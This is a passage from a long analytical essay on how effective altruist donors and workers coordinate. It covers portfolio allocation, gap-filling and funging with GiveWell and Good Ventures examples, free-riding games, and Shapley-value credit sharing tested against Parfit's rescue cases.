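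That proviso takes away much of the help, because a donor who expects the other to choose GiveDirectly will choose it too, whether or not she thinks as a member of a team. Both donors would back the campaign if they came to expect it of each other, and either can start that change by phoning the other. This fits Greaves's view that altruists need deliberate coordination but no group agent. With Dietz's numbers, a donor who thought there was even a one in a million chance of the other joining should back the campaign on single-player grounds. Dietz leaves open whether effective altruists are missing any such opportunity. Members of one of the movement's organisations had donated about $25 million by then, which they might have spent on the 2016 political campaigns instead. But Hillary Clinton lost to Donald Trump despite outspending him by about $370 million.

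Todd quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan's reply to the charge of individualism: "I am neither a community nor a state." Todd agrees that a person controls only her own actions, but thinks people who ask only which individual action is best tend to overlook some of the best ones, such as taking a job so that someone else can leave it. Todd's view seems the most defensible reading of the portfolio approach, and it doesn't depend on whether groups have obligations.

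### Whether anyone can work out the best allocation

80,000 Hours concedes that fully matching people to roles is not practically possible. Ten people can fill ten jobs in more than 3.6 million ways. A computer could quickly find the best arrangement given data on what each person would achieve in each job, but nobody has that data, so the ideal allocation is very hard to know. Some people also won't move. And if the community is far from its ideal allocation, a member may do the most good in a position she wouldn't hold if everyone else were acting optimally.

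The method works better for a few people who know each other. When 80,000 Hours was starting, Todd and a colleague, Matt, were each considering whether to run it or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd took the job and Matt became one of its largest early donors. The organisation would have struggled for money if both had worked there, and Todd says it would never have existed if both had earned to give.

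Most applicants know far less about the alternatives. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* describes candidates who say they are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database and should therefore stay where they are. The writer, who hires for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, thinks these candidates forget to ask what is needed elsewhere. A nonprofit may need a fairly ordinary graphic designer more than that company needs the world's best database optimiser. In the writer's experience, comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them, because usually only the hiring manager knows who else is available. The writer advises people to apply anyway and let the hiring manager compare them.

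People also compare themselves with the wrong group. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of someone whose friends are all better than she is at starting new projects. She may conclude that she should do something else, but starting projects might still be her comparative advantage, because few people in the wider community are able and willing to start good ones. Hiring managers can correct some of these errors. 80,000 Hours suggests asking them how much more an applicant would achieve than the next-best candidate, and what that candidate would otherwise do. Their answers provide most of the inputs to Amy's formula, and she can get them without knowing the community's ideal allocation.

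80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* compares the community's actual allocation with the one surveyed members thought ideal, but calls this "top-down" method just one way of deciding what to do. 80,000 Hours thinks comparing specific opportunities with the bar is probably more important. It says the portfolio should play "a minor role" in choosing a career, beside personal fit, the skills and connections a job would build, and other evidence about which problems are most pressing.

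A common bar, like Oehlsen's minimum for grants, already moves money towards the best split without anyone calculating it, so the concession is smaller than it looks. Jobs are harder to compare with a bar, since their value depends on who fills them. For jobs, 80,000 Hours uses the portfolio mainly as a tie-breaker, advising someone who can work in either of two areas and is unsure which suits her better to lean towards the one that has less than its ideal share.

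## The view that individuals should fill the gaps others leave

80,000 Hours uses the ideal portfolio mainly to break ties, but some donors in effective altruism make it their main rule. They compare what the community spends on each cause with what they think it should spend, then put all their own money where the shortfall is greatest, even if that means giving nothing to the cause they think most important. *Total funding by cause area* describes this strategy as giving where one expects to differ most from the community.

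### A small donor beside a dominant funder

An analogy from the movement's forum shows how this can make sense. Ten managers each invest $1 million of a shared $10 million fund and will split the profits equally. Alice thinks the fund should hold 70 percent stocks and 30 percent bonds, but the other nine tell her they will buy only stocks. If she divides her own million 70/30, the fund will hold 97 percent stocks. She instead buys only bonds, even though she wants the fund to hold mostly stocks, because that lowers its share of stocks to 90 percent, as close to her ideal as she can get.

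The same thing happens in the model with two causes. Suppose one large funder holds 90 of the community's 100 units and puts 81 into AI risk and 9 into pandemics. Small donors hold the other 10 and accept the weights of 3 and 1, so they want a 75/25 split. Even if they all give to pandemics, the split is 81/19 and pandemics still get less than the 25 units they want, so none of them should give to AI risk. By the small donors' values, the community's 100 units then do as much good as 99 units split 75/25. If the small donors had all given to AI risk, the 100 units would have done as much good as 90 split that way.

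As long as the funder's grants stay fixed, this advice is single-player reasoning with the donor's own weights. It is still useful, because people tend to divide their own gifts the way they would like everyone's money divided. But comparing gaps in percentage points can mislead a donor. With logarithmic returns, the marginal return of a cause is proportional to its ideal share divided by its actual share. If a donor wants one cause to have 50 percent of the money and it has 40, while another should have 10 percent and has 5, the first gap is larger, but her next dollar does more good in the second cause, which has only half its ideal share.

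She also has to decide whose money to count. If she counts only effective altruists' money, protecting democracy looks badly underfunded, because they give it almost nothing. But many other donors and governments fund it, and their spending also lowers the return on hers.

### Funging and the giver's dilemma

The large funder may also react to what the small donors do. Suppose it wants the total to be split 90/10 between AI risk and pandemics, and decides after everyone else. If the small donors give their 10 units to pandemics, it puts all 90 of its own into AI risk. If they give to AI risk, it puts 80 there and 10 into pandemics. The split is 90/10 either way, so the small donors have no influence on it.

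GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes a real case that GiveWell faced in 2014. A donor had privately said he would give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a charity that supports deworming programmes. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that year. The donor, who was especially keen on SCI, put the maximum at $8.3 million.

If GiveWell made full use of what it knew, it would direct little or no further money to SCI, because the donor's million and other expected gifts would bring the total to $6.3 million anyway. His gift would then add nothing to SCI's budget. If he had kept quiet, GiveWell would have steered another $1 million to SCI to reach its target, and he could have brought the total to $7.3 million. GiveWell therefore gains by learning the donor's plans before it sets a target, but he does better to conceal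 them until GiveWell's other donors have given.

GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two outcomes, so the donor's million added half a million to SCI's budget and freed half a million for other charities. The Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit, also splits the gain equally when two parties cooperate.

A reader suggested instead averaging the two preferred maximums, weighted by the money each side controlled, which gives about $6.77 million. But the reader pointed out that if the donor had named a maximum of $25 million, his $1 million gift would have raised the target by $4.35 million. A donor could therefore raise the target under this rule by exaggerating his preferred maximum, whereas GiveWell's compromise depended only on the size of the gift.

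A similar problem arose with money donors had given GiveWell to pass on to its recommended charities. Suppose Barbara gives $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation in early December, and the charity reaches its maximum later that month. If GiveWell keeps to its published allocation, Barbara's gift adds $10,000 to the charity's budget, but GiveWell knowingly sends the charity more than it can use well. If GiveWell instead redirects the money it holds, Barbara's gift has in effect funded other charities.

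GiveWell planned to redirect the money, but offered to raise a charity's maximum by half the gift of any donor who wrote in to disagree. It expected few to write, since most seemed happy to leave the decision to GiveWell. A donor could still evade the policy by giving late or in secret, but GiveWell would eventually learn of the gift and account for it in a later target.

### How much of a gap should a large funder fill?

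A foundation can't bargain with thousands of individuals one by one, so it needs a rule. The table compares six rules for a charity that can use $10 million well and receives $2 million from individuals.

| Foundation's rule | Foundation gives | Charity receives | Added by one more dollar from an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the whole gap, as if alone | $10m | $12m | $1, but the charity can't use it well |
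| Wait, then fill whatever remains | $8m | $10m | $0 |
| Match what individuals give | $2m | $4m | $2 |
| Give a fixed half of the gap | $5m | $7m | $1 |
| Give half, then half of what remains | $6.5m | $8.5m | $0.50 |
| Give half, then top up to 80 percent | $6m | $8m | $0 until individuals have given $3m, then $1 |

If the foundation waits, the charity gets exactly what it needs, at least in the first year. But individuals then have no reason to give to it unless they also like whatever the foundation would fund with the money saved. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali predicts that donors might not notice for a couple of years but would eventually realise that their gifts made no difference. He cites experiments in which people who contribute to a common pot adjust slowly to a change in incentives.

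Matching has the opposite effect on incentives, but it lets individuals decide how much the foundation gives and to whom. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) therefore settled on fixed shares. Good Ventures would give at least the larger of two amounts: the full cost of the most valuable opportunities, which was $24.9 million that year, or half the total for all opportunities that met its funding standard and suited individual donors. The second amount was larger, so GiveWell recommended about $44.4 million. Ali thought this was defensible because the foundation moves first and individuals can see what is left for them. The two mixed rules at the bottom of the table, which he and GiveWell also discussed, reduce the risk of large unfilled gaps but weaken the incentive to give.

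When a foundation funds a fixed share of a gap each year, an individual's gift can displace more of the foundation's money than that share suggests. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) notes that an unfilled gap can carry over to the next year. Suppose the foundation funds half the gap each year and the whole remainder carries over. If an individual gives an extra $100 this year, the foundation gives $50 less next year, $25 less the year after, and so on, until it has given $100 less in total. An individual who wants her gift to add something should therefore prefer a need that will be gone by next year.

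Half is not obviously the right share, either. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objects that the policy treats other donors as adversaries before they have done anything uncooperative. He also argues that Good Ventures has so much more money than GiveWell's other donors that its fair share is probably above 80 percent. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, replied that individual giving would grow, but would grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, adds that a funder known for closing every gap would give others a reason to avoid the causes it likes.

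*How should large donors coordinate with small donors* suggests that this might not be a bad thing, because if Good Ventures funded the recommended charities fully, small donors could look for new projects that it had missed. Karnofsky instead thought that small donors would give most of the freed-up money to less effective charities, and that this would outweigh the extra good done by full funding, but he described the overall comparison as a guess. Good Ventures abandoned the formula in 2016 and has since given according to a budget that does not depend on the size of the gaps.

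### The charge of free-riding

So far the gap-filler's problem has been that others may undo her gift. Sbehmer (2020), in *Effective altruism and free riding*, objects that even when her gift has its full effect, she may be exploiting the people whose spending created the gap. Free-riding here means leaving others to fund a cause that many people value, while spending on one that only you value. In Sbehmer's example, two altruists, a utilitarian and an environmentalist, have $1,000 each. The utilitarian's favourite cause is AI safety, the environmentalist's is nature conservation, and neither sees any value in the other's favourite. Each values a dollar spent on climate change two thirds as much as a dollar spent on their own favourite.

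The table gives the results in dollars' worth of each funder's favourite cause, with the utilitarian's result first.

| | Environmentalist funds climate | Environmentalist funds conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian funds climate | 1,333 / 1,333 | 667 / 1,667 |
| Utilitarian funds AI safety | 1,667 / 667 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Each player does better by funding their own favourite cause, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000. If both had funded climate change, each would have ended up with 33 percent more. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if both players follow the standard advice to look for neglected causes, both will defect. For example, once the environmentalist funds climate work, the utilitarian will see that it has money and AI safety has none.

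Adding a third funder makes cooperation more valuable. Suppose the third funder favours anti-ageing research and the values are otherwise the same. If all three fund climate change, each gets two thirds of 3,000, or 2,000, which is 100 percent more than the 1,000 each gets when they act separately. The 50 percent gain given in Sbehmer's essay is the increase over the 1,333 each got in the two-person case.

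The gain from cooperation depends on how much funders value the shared second choice relative to their favourites. If returns are constant and *n* equally rich funders value it at a fraction *v* of their favourites, cooperation multiplies each one's result by *n* × *v*. Two funders therefore gain only if the fraction is above one half. A donor who thinks her favourite does ten times as much good as the joint project needs more than ten funders before joining is worthwhile. Many effective altruists believe in differences that large, so for them the example's 33 percent is a poor guide.

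Diminishing returns change this calculation. In *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023) consider two donors with $6 each and three charities. One donor likes charities A and B, the other likes B and C, and each scores an outcome by multiplying the amounts her two charities receive, which is equivalent to adding up logarithmic returns. If each donor fills the gaps the other leaves, every charity gets $4 and each donor scores 16. If B got $6 and the others got $3 each, both donors would score 18. Gap-filling underfunds B because each donor ignores the good her money does by the other's values.

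It also rewards donors who hide their preferences. If the first donor pretends to like only A and gives it her whole $6, the second will divide her own money equally between B and C. The first donor then scores 18, while the second's score falls from 16 to 9.

But this problem doesn't arise for donors who mainly want balance, in the sense that each judges an outcome by whichever of her charities receives least. The equal split is then the best they can do, and Brandt and colleagues prove that gap-filling always leads such donors to an efficient result. In their example, one donor has $900 for charities A, B and C, and another has $100 for C and D. If both divide their money equally, C gets $350 and D gets $50. If the second donor fills gaps instead, she gives everything to D, so A, B and C get $300 each and D gets $100. Donors can reach this result without a central planner if charities publish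 what they receive and donors keep adjusting their gifts.

Where donors' values do clash, a shared fund can help. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Nash product rule, which picks the allocation with the highest product of the donors' utilities, giving more weight to donors who contribute more. For Sbehmer's two funders, the rule puts all $2,000 into climate change. It never spends a donor's money on something she considers worthless, and each extra dollar she contributes adds at least a dollar to the projects she accepts.

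The rule relies on donors being honest. If the utilitarian said climate work was worth only 0.4 times as much as AI safety, the rule would move $333 to AI safety, raising the utilitarian's true result from 1,333 to 1,444 and cutting the environmentalist's to 1,111. Brandl and colleagues cite a theorem that no efficient rule can prevent this kind of misreporting unless it lets one person dictate the outcome.

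### What the whole world would choose

A commenter on Sbehmer's essay proposes a version of gap-filling meant to avoid the free-riding. Altruists should first ask how the whole world would divide its effort if everyone's values counted and people had made every mutually beneficial trade. They should then fund whatever falls furthest short of that allocation, especially where they have a comparative advantage. Donors would thus measure gaps against a compromise among everyone's values instead of their own ideal.

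The reply suggests that effective altruists might keep most of their current priorities. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe that could kill them, but each government has reason to leave the cost to others. Americans act as if a statistical life were worth about $5 million, so the commenter roughly calculates that 330 million of them should be willing to pay more than $1.5 trillion to reduce such a risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If future generations and animals counted, the world would spend far more on them too.

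Sbehmer doubts this last step. Cooperation benefits people who each control resources they can give up. Animals and future people control none, so their interests count only as far as present people care about them. That is true of bargaining, but the reply can also be made as a moral claim about whose interests should matter. A donor who accepts that claim should admit that she is no longer describing a deal other funders would agree to. Sbehmer also thinks it would be a convenient coincidence if the causes chosen by people with unusual values were the ones the world would choose.

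The free-riding charge does not always apply. People with identical values and beliefs cannot exploit one another, since they all want the same overall allocation. If other funders will never cooperate, a donor who gives to the shared cause takes money from their favourite cause and gets nothing in return. Sbehmer is unsure how often altruists outside the movement cooperate, and so how much damage the movement's advice could do.

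### When filling a gap provokes countermoves

Filling gaps seems harder to defend in the fund managers' case when many people reason like Alice. Suppose 50 of 100 managers want only stocks and 50 want an even split between stocks and bonds. If they all invest by their own ideals, the fund holds 75 percent stocks. If the second group fills the gap by buying only bonds, the fund holds 50 percent stocks, as that group wanted, and the first group can't raise the share because it already holds only stocks. If the two groups are equally likely to be right, 75 percent seems the better compromise.

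Small disagreements can have the same effect. Say half the community wants 70 percent of all effort to go to AI risk and the other half wants 60 percent, with the rest going to pandemics. If each half reacts to the other, the first ends up putting all its effort into AI risk and the second puts four fifths of its effort into pandemics, although both think AI risk should get most of the total. The total settles at 60/40, as the second half wanted, so only the first could do better, by hiding its plans until the second had committed. If enough donors hid their plans, a community that relies on published surveys and grant data would lose them.

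Governments also adjust their spending in response to private gifts. Jaag (2026) models this in *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy*. In a simple version with logarithmic preferences, if a city wants a tenth of its total resources to go to a hospital, a $1 million gift raises the hospital's budget by only $100,000, and the other $900,000 goes to other services. The donor can insist that the city keep its own contribution at the old level. The hospital then gets the full million, but the other services don't get that extra money.

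Gap-filling works best when the larger funder is not trying to keep a cause's total funding at a fixed level. Good Ventures, for example, withdrew from areas including wild animal welfare and digital minds, and Dustin Moskovitz said he favoured other people funding them. A small donor who steps in there need not worry much that he will offset her gift, though she still has to watch for other donors filling the same gap at the same time. If a funder has stayed out because it thinks the work is poor, she should find out why before giving, since it may know something she doesn't.

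She can also ask whether a gift from her would change a planned grant. Donors who work through the same grantmaker can settle this directly, and more of them now do. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. Its staff can see both Good Ventures' plans and the other donors' plans, but a donor whose values differ from theirs has to trust them not to use her money to free up someone else's.

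## The view that credit for joint work should be shared

Most charitable projects need several people, and often each of them can truthfully say that the project would have failed without her. Suppose a founder has a plan for a charity that would do 100 units of good, and a funder has the money for it. Neither can achieve anything alone, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 units. Adding their impacts together gives 200 units, twice as much good as the charity did.

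*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, which gives a similar example with four organisations, argues that this only looks like a paradox. What would happen if the founder dropped out is a different question from what would happen if everyone did, so the individual impacts need not sum to the joint impact. That is correct, but it doesn't settle how people should choose. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that altruists who each maximise their counterfactual impact can do less good together than they could, and that each should instead maximise a fair share of the joint result. He calculates this share using the Shapley value, which would have split the disputed gain equally between GiveWell and its deworming donor.

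### How the Shapley value divides credit

The economist Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Imagine that the participants arrive one at a time and each gets credit for whatever she adds on arrival. Someone who arrives early may add nothing because the others she needs aren't there yet, so the rule averages her credit over every order in which they could have arrived. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an encyclopedia entry, gives a formula equivalent to this:

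credit of *i* = Σ [(|*S*| − 1)! · (*n* − |*S*|)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* that includes participant *i*. There are *n* participants, |*S*| of them in the group, *v*(*S*) is the good the group could do by itself, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The last bracket is what *i* adds to the rest of the group. The fraction before it is the share of all orders of arrival in which *i* comes just after the rest of that group and before everyone else.

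Now suppose there are two funders, A and B, and either could pay for the whole charity. Three people can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Founder adds | Funder A adds | Funder B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Founder, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, founder, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, founder, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, founder | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, founder | 100 | 0 | 0 |
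| **Average (Shapley value)** | **66.7** | **16.7** | **16.7** |
| **Counterfactual impact** | **100** | **0** | **0** |

The formula gives the same result. Funder A makes a difference only in the group made up of her and the founder. The fraction for that group is 1! · 1! / 3!, or one sixth, so her share of the 100 is about 16.7. Each funder's counterfactual impact is zero because the other would have paid.

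Sempere gets the same numbers for a charity with a job worth 100 units and two equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The more applicants there are, the more of the credit goes to the charity. With six applicants, the charity gets 85.7 units and each applicant gets 2.4.

According to Sobolev, the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the total and that anyone who never adds anything gets none. Symmetry means that interchangeable participants get equal credit. Linearity means that a participant's credit for two projects taken together is the sum of her credits for each.

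Counterfactual impact lacks the first property, since people's individual impacts can add up to less or more than the total. Sempere's example is the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value gives each half the credit.

Funging has a similar effect. Sempere supposes that the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, which leads DFID, then Britain's aid department, to move $500,000 it would have spent on nets to something half as useful. Together they do as much good as $1.25 million spent on nets. The foundation's counterfactual impact is $750,000 and DFID's is $250,000, so $250,000 of the good is credited to neither. Their Shapley values are $875,000 and $375,000, which add up to the full $1.25 million.

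### The case for choosing by shared credit

Sempere's main argument is that people who maximise counterfactual impact can get stuck in a weak joint project. Suppose two people run a project that does 100 units of good and needs them both, but each could do 60 units by working alone instead. The table shows the total good done.

| | Her partner stays | Her partner leaves |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 100 | 60 |
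| She leaves | 60 | 120 |

If her partner stays, she does more good by staying too, since leaving would cut the total from 100 to 60. Her partner reasons the same way, so they go on producing 100 when they could produce 120. If each instead compares a half share of the joint project, 50, with the 60 she could do alone, both leave. Sempere also imagines twenty people who are all indispensable to a project worth 100, although each could do 10 units of good alone. Judged by counterfactual impact, each should stay, since 100 is more than 10, but they would produce 200 by working separately.

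This is the same difficulty as Regan's case of Whiff and Poof, who could both act correctly and still miss the better outcome. Counterfactual reasoning fails to get the two partners out of the weak project, though it wouldn't have led them there. If they had started apart, neither would have had a reason to join, because a project with one person in it produces nothing.

Sempere also makes the general claim that people who each maximise their credit per dollar will together do the most good per dollar. His proof, which he calls informal, assumes that donors can divide their fixed budgets as they like, and it treats every dollar as a separate participant. Donors fund projects in order of credit per dollar, starting with the highest.

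This works if each project has a fixed price and a fixed value, and if donors work down the list together. A dollar's credit is then the project's value divided by its cost, which is the ratio an ordinary grantmaker would use to rank projects anyway. It doesn't work for donors who choose separately. Shared credit can lead them to leave a joint project that is too weak, but it doesn't bring them together for a strong one. In Broi's example, one project is easy and the other is systemic and needs both donors. A donor who moves to the systemic project alone gets no credit, so donors who maximise shared credit will stay with the easy one.

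### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit had attacked a simpler form of credit-sharing 35 years earlier, in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). He calls it the Share-of-the-Total View and lists it first among five mistakes in moral mathematics. In his example, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and the weight of four people on a platform would lift them out. Five people are available, one of whom could instead save ten other people by herself. If all five stand on the platform, each person's share is twenty lives. Because twenty is more than ten, the view tells the fifth person to join the others, and ten people would die needlessly.

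In another version, only four people are available, all four are needed to save the hundred miners, and one of them could instead save fifty other people by herself. Her share of the credit for the miners would be 25 lives, so on this view she would leave, and fifty more people would die than if she had stayed.

Parfit tries to repair the view by adjusting a rescuer's share for the effect her joining has on the others' shares. If all four rescuers are needed to save 100 lives, she gets credit for her own 25 and for the 75 her joining adds to the others' shares, a total of 100. But each of the four can now claim all 100, so they are no longer sharing credit. Parfit concludes that she should do whatever results in the most lives saved.

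Unlike an equal share, the Shapley value can take account of what people could have done elsewhere. Sempere argued in 2020 that this lets it handle both missions. When all four are needed, the full group can save 100 people, and any smaller group that includes her can save 50, because she can save them on her own. She adds 50 lives if she joins first, second or third and 100 if she joins last, for an average of 62.5. If she abandons the miners, she adds 50 in every order. So she correctly gets more credit for helping the miners.

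But sharing the credit doesn't affect which choice is best for her here. Her decision changes only the result for all four, not what the smaller groups could have done, so her credit rises by a quarter of any increase in that result. The choice that gets her the most credit is therefore always the one that saves the most lives, as Parfit recommends. If the two partners in the weak joint project calculated their credit this way, each would stay for as long as the other did.

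A commenter on David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that maximising shared credit is redundant if it leads to the same choices as maximising expected good, and predictably does less good if it leads to different ones.

### Credit for work that adds nothing

The three-person charity shows how the advice can lead to a worse result. Suppose the founder and funder A are already going ahead, and B is deciding what to do with her money. She could become a second, unnecessary funder, or she could pay for a separate project worth 10 that nobody else will fund. If she chooses the option that gives her more credit, she joins the charity, because her share there is 16.7 and the separate project would give her only 10. The total is then 100, when it could have been 110.

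Manheim defended shared credit with the example of the COVID-19 vaccines. AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna all succeeded at about the same time, so the counterfactual value of each vaccine seems tiny, although having a vaccine was worth a great deal. If each team had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that a particular team would be the only one to succeed was 12.5 percent. For the three teams this adds up to 37.5 percent, while the chance of getting at least one vaccine was 87.5 percent. Manheim worries that if the benefits had been smaller, each team could have decided that its 12.5 percent chance wasn't worth the cost, and there would have been no vaccine.

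A commenter replies that 12.5 percent is right only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they might drop out for the same reason, each team is more likely to make the difference between success and failure. The commenter then supposes that success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2.

| Teams | Expected benefit | Total cost | Net benefit | Benefit added by the last team | Each team's share of the benefit |
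|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 |

One or two teams would be best. A third would add only 1 in benefit at a cost of 2, but its share of the total benefit would be 2.33, so it should take part if credit is shared. Vasco Grilo, who worked out the shares in this discussion, replies that a team would also compare its share with what else it could do with the money.

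That is reasonable, but it can cause the opposite error. If the same money could do 3 units of good elsewhere, three teams that decide at the same time, each expecting a 2.33-unit share of the credit for the vaccine, will all go elsewhere. No one then works on the vaccine, although the first team to do so would have added 4 units.

### Better counterfactuals

Critics of shared credit reply that these difficulties come from miscalculating counterfactuals. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) describes four people who can save a hundred lives together or fifty each alone. If each claims the full hundred for joining, it seems that they will all join and save a hundred people instead of two hundred. But whether each person should join depends on what the others would do. If one person's leaving would lead the other three to start their own rescues, she should leave, because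 two hundred people would then be saved. If the others would stay whatever she did, she should join, because leaving would save only fifty people instead of a hundred.

The essay concludes that every apparent counterexample can be resolved in this way. That conclusion seems too strong, because if each of the four correctly expects the others to stay, they will still save a hundred people instead of two hundred.

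The essay is more persuasive about what to do next, because a person who thinks about how others will respond will see the value of talking to them. In the two-person project, she should leave even without talking to her partner unless she thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that her partner will stay. If they talk, they can agree to separate. The vaccine teams could likewise agree that one of them should stand aside.

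Manheim came to agree that Shapley values were the wrong tool for deciding what to fund. But he objected that telling people to model counterfactuals better is like telling them to "get the correct answer", since they often don't know how others will respond.

As a compromise, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested applying the Shapley value only to people whose decisions are still "live". If funder A has already paid, A is part of the background, and B can see that another gift adds nothing. Grilo points out that with only one live participant, the Shapley value and counterfactual impact are the same. This applies to a donor who decides after everyone else has committed, and to a community that coordinates fully, since it can act as a single agent would. Its members can then choose the best joint plan, as in the portfolio approach, without dividing the credit.

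Sharing credit can therefore lead to different choices only when several people are still deciding and can't fully coordinate. Manheim thinks effective altruists are often in that position with outside funders, because both sides adjust their budgets every year. Someone who treats last year's decisions as settled may be ignoring her influence on next year's.

Sempere added in 2020 that treating commitments as settled invites manipulation. A donor who wants others to fund his favourite charity can commit to it early, knowing that they will then find it worthwhile to complete the project. This is a problem, but the other donors can deal with it without dividing any credit. They can consider how much they would lose by becoming known for always following, and refuse when that loss is too great.

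### Rewards, track records and shared bills

Some people disagree about shared credit because they are answering different questions. The philosopher Leif Wenar, whom the 2026 essay criticises, objects to donors who say they saved a boy's life by paying for a bednet, since his mother also had to trust the aid workers and use the net. A reader of *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* suggests that Wenar is asking who deserves credit, while Parfit is asking what to do. A donor can accept that the mother deserves much of the credit and still give, because without the gift the boy would have died.

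Shares are useful when there is a fixed amount to divide. A prize fund of 100 can't pay both the founder and the funder 100, but it can pay each of them 50. But rewards also influence what people do next, as competition for credit does among scientists.

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, describe the trade-off. If each person's reward equals what they add, the best allocation is always an equilibrium, but the rewards may not add up to the value produced. Shapley rewards do add up, and they guarantee at least one equilibrium in the paper's games, but it may be inefficient. The three vaccine teams would all compete under Shapley rewards, whereas the third would drop out if each team were rewarded with what it added.

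Neither the Shapley value nor crediting people with what they add is the better rule in every setting. The second rule makes the best allocation stable, but it can leave worse allocations stable too. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) compares the worst equilibria under each rule, and the Shapley value does better by that measure. In one of its illustrations, the best possible rule improves on the Shapley value by a factor of 1.17 and on the other rule by a factor of 1.45.

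*Compensation Design* (2026) favours paying people based on what each person adds, rather than by Shapley value, when the payer has a fixed budget. Shapley payments can leave the group with no stable outcome, even if each person's costs are small compared with the budget. Payments based on what each person adds always allow a stable outcome if returns diminish, and when costs are small, that outcome achieves at least about half of the best possible value.

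Dividing credit can also help a grantmaker judge track records, since she may reward the same success twice if two charities each claim all of it. But each charity's share depends on whom she counts as a participant. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million and vaccinates 30 percent of its 10 million people. A small charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated and raise the rate to 35 percent.

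| How the grantmaker counts | People credited to the charity | Charity's cost per vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 500,000 | $0.20 |
| Shapley value, government as one participant | 250,000 | $0.40 |
| Shapley value, government as ten necessary agencies | 45,454 | $2.20 |

The charity does the same work in each row, but its cost per vaccination rises more than fivefold between the last two rows, only because the grantmaker has divided the government into more parts. The 2026 essay has a similar objection. If a donor pays $100 for someone to deliver a life-saving medicine, she shares the credit with that person, but if she pays for a robot to deliver it, she keeps all the credit.

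To calculate the Shapley value, the grantmaker would also need to know what each possible group of participants would have achieved. With 20 participants, there are more than a million possible groups. Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value could in principle assess projects with thresholds, such as clearing the boulders in their farmer example, but that in aid and development it requires far more information than anyone has.

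A bill is easier to divide, since the participants can get a price for each combination. Say two charities need to send supplies to neighbouring districts. Separate trips would cost them $6,000 and $9,000, and a joint trip would cost $10,000. If each paid only what it added to the cost of the other's trip, they would pay $1,000 and $4,000, which covers half the bill. Their Shapley shares, $3,500 and $6,500, cover the whole bill, and each charity pays less than it would alone.

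### A crowded or an empty cause

When the members of a cause are interchangeable, the Shapley value gives each of them the average good done per member. But someone choosing a cause needs to know the marginal return, which is lower than the average when returns diminish. Shared credit therefore makes crowded causes look better than they are.

Suppose four teams are working on a problem worth 100, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of solving it. A fifth team with the same chance would add only 3.1 units of good, but its share of the credit would be 19.4. If it instead worked on a problem worth 20 that nobody else was working on, it would add 10, and its share would also be 10. The shared-credit view therefore implies that it should join the other four.

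The same thing happens in the model with two causes. When the community is split 80/20 between AI risk and pandemics, the biology graduate does more good in pandemics. But if she takes the good each cause does beyond its first unit and divides it equally among that cause's members, her share is 0.163 in AI risk and 0.145 in pandemics, so she would choose AI risk.

If all 100 members chose this way, they would settle at about 82/18 instead of 75/25. This split wastes only about 1.5 percent of their effort, but it is a counterexample to Sempere's general claim, because every member has a fixed budget and goes wherever her credit is highest.

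When a project has a threshold, shared credit has the opposite bias. Suppose a campaign worth 100 needs ten people and nine have committed. If the graduate joins, she adds 100 but is credited with only 10. Under shared credit she would therefore prefer to work alone in an empty cause where she could do 20 units of good, and the campaign would fail. She should join if she thinks the other nine are more than 20 percent likely to all keep their word, and she can ask them whether they will.

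## The view that people with short and long AI timelines should trade

People who disagree about what matters most can sometimes both do better by exchanging favours than by acting separately. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost.

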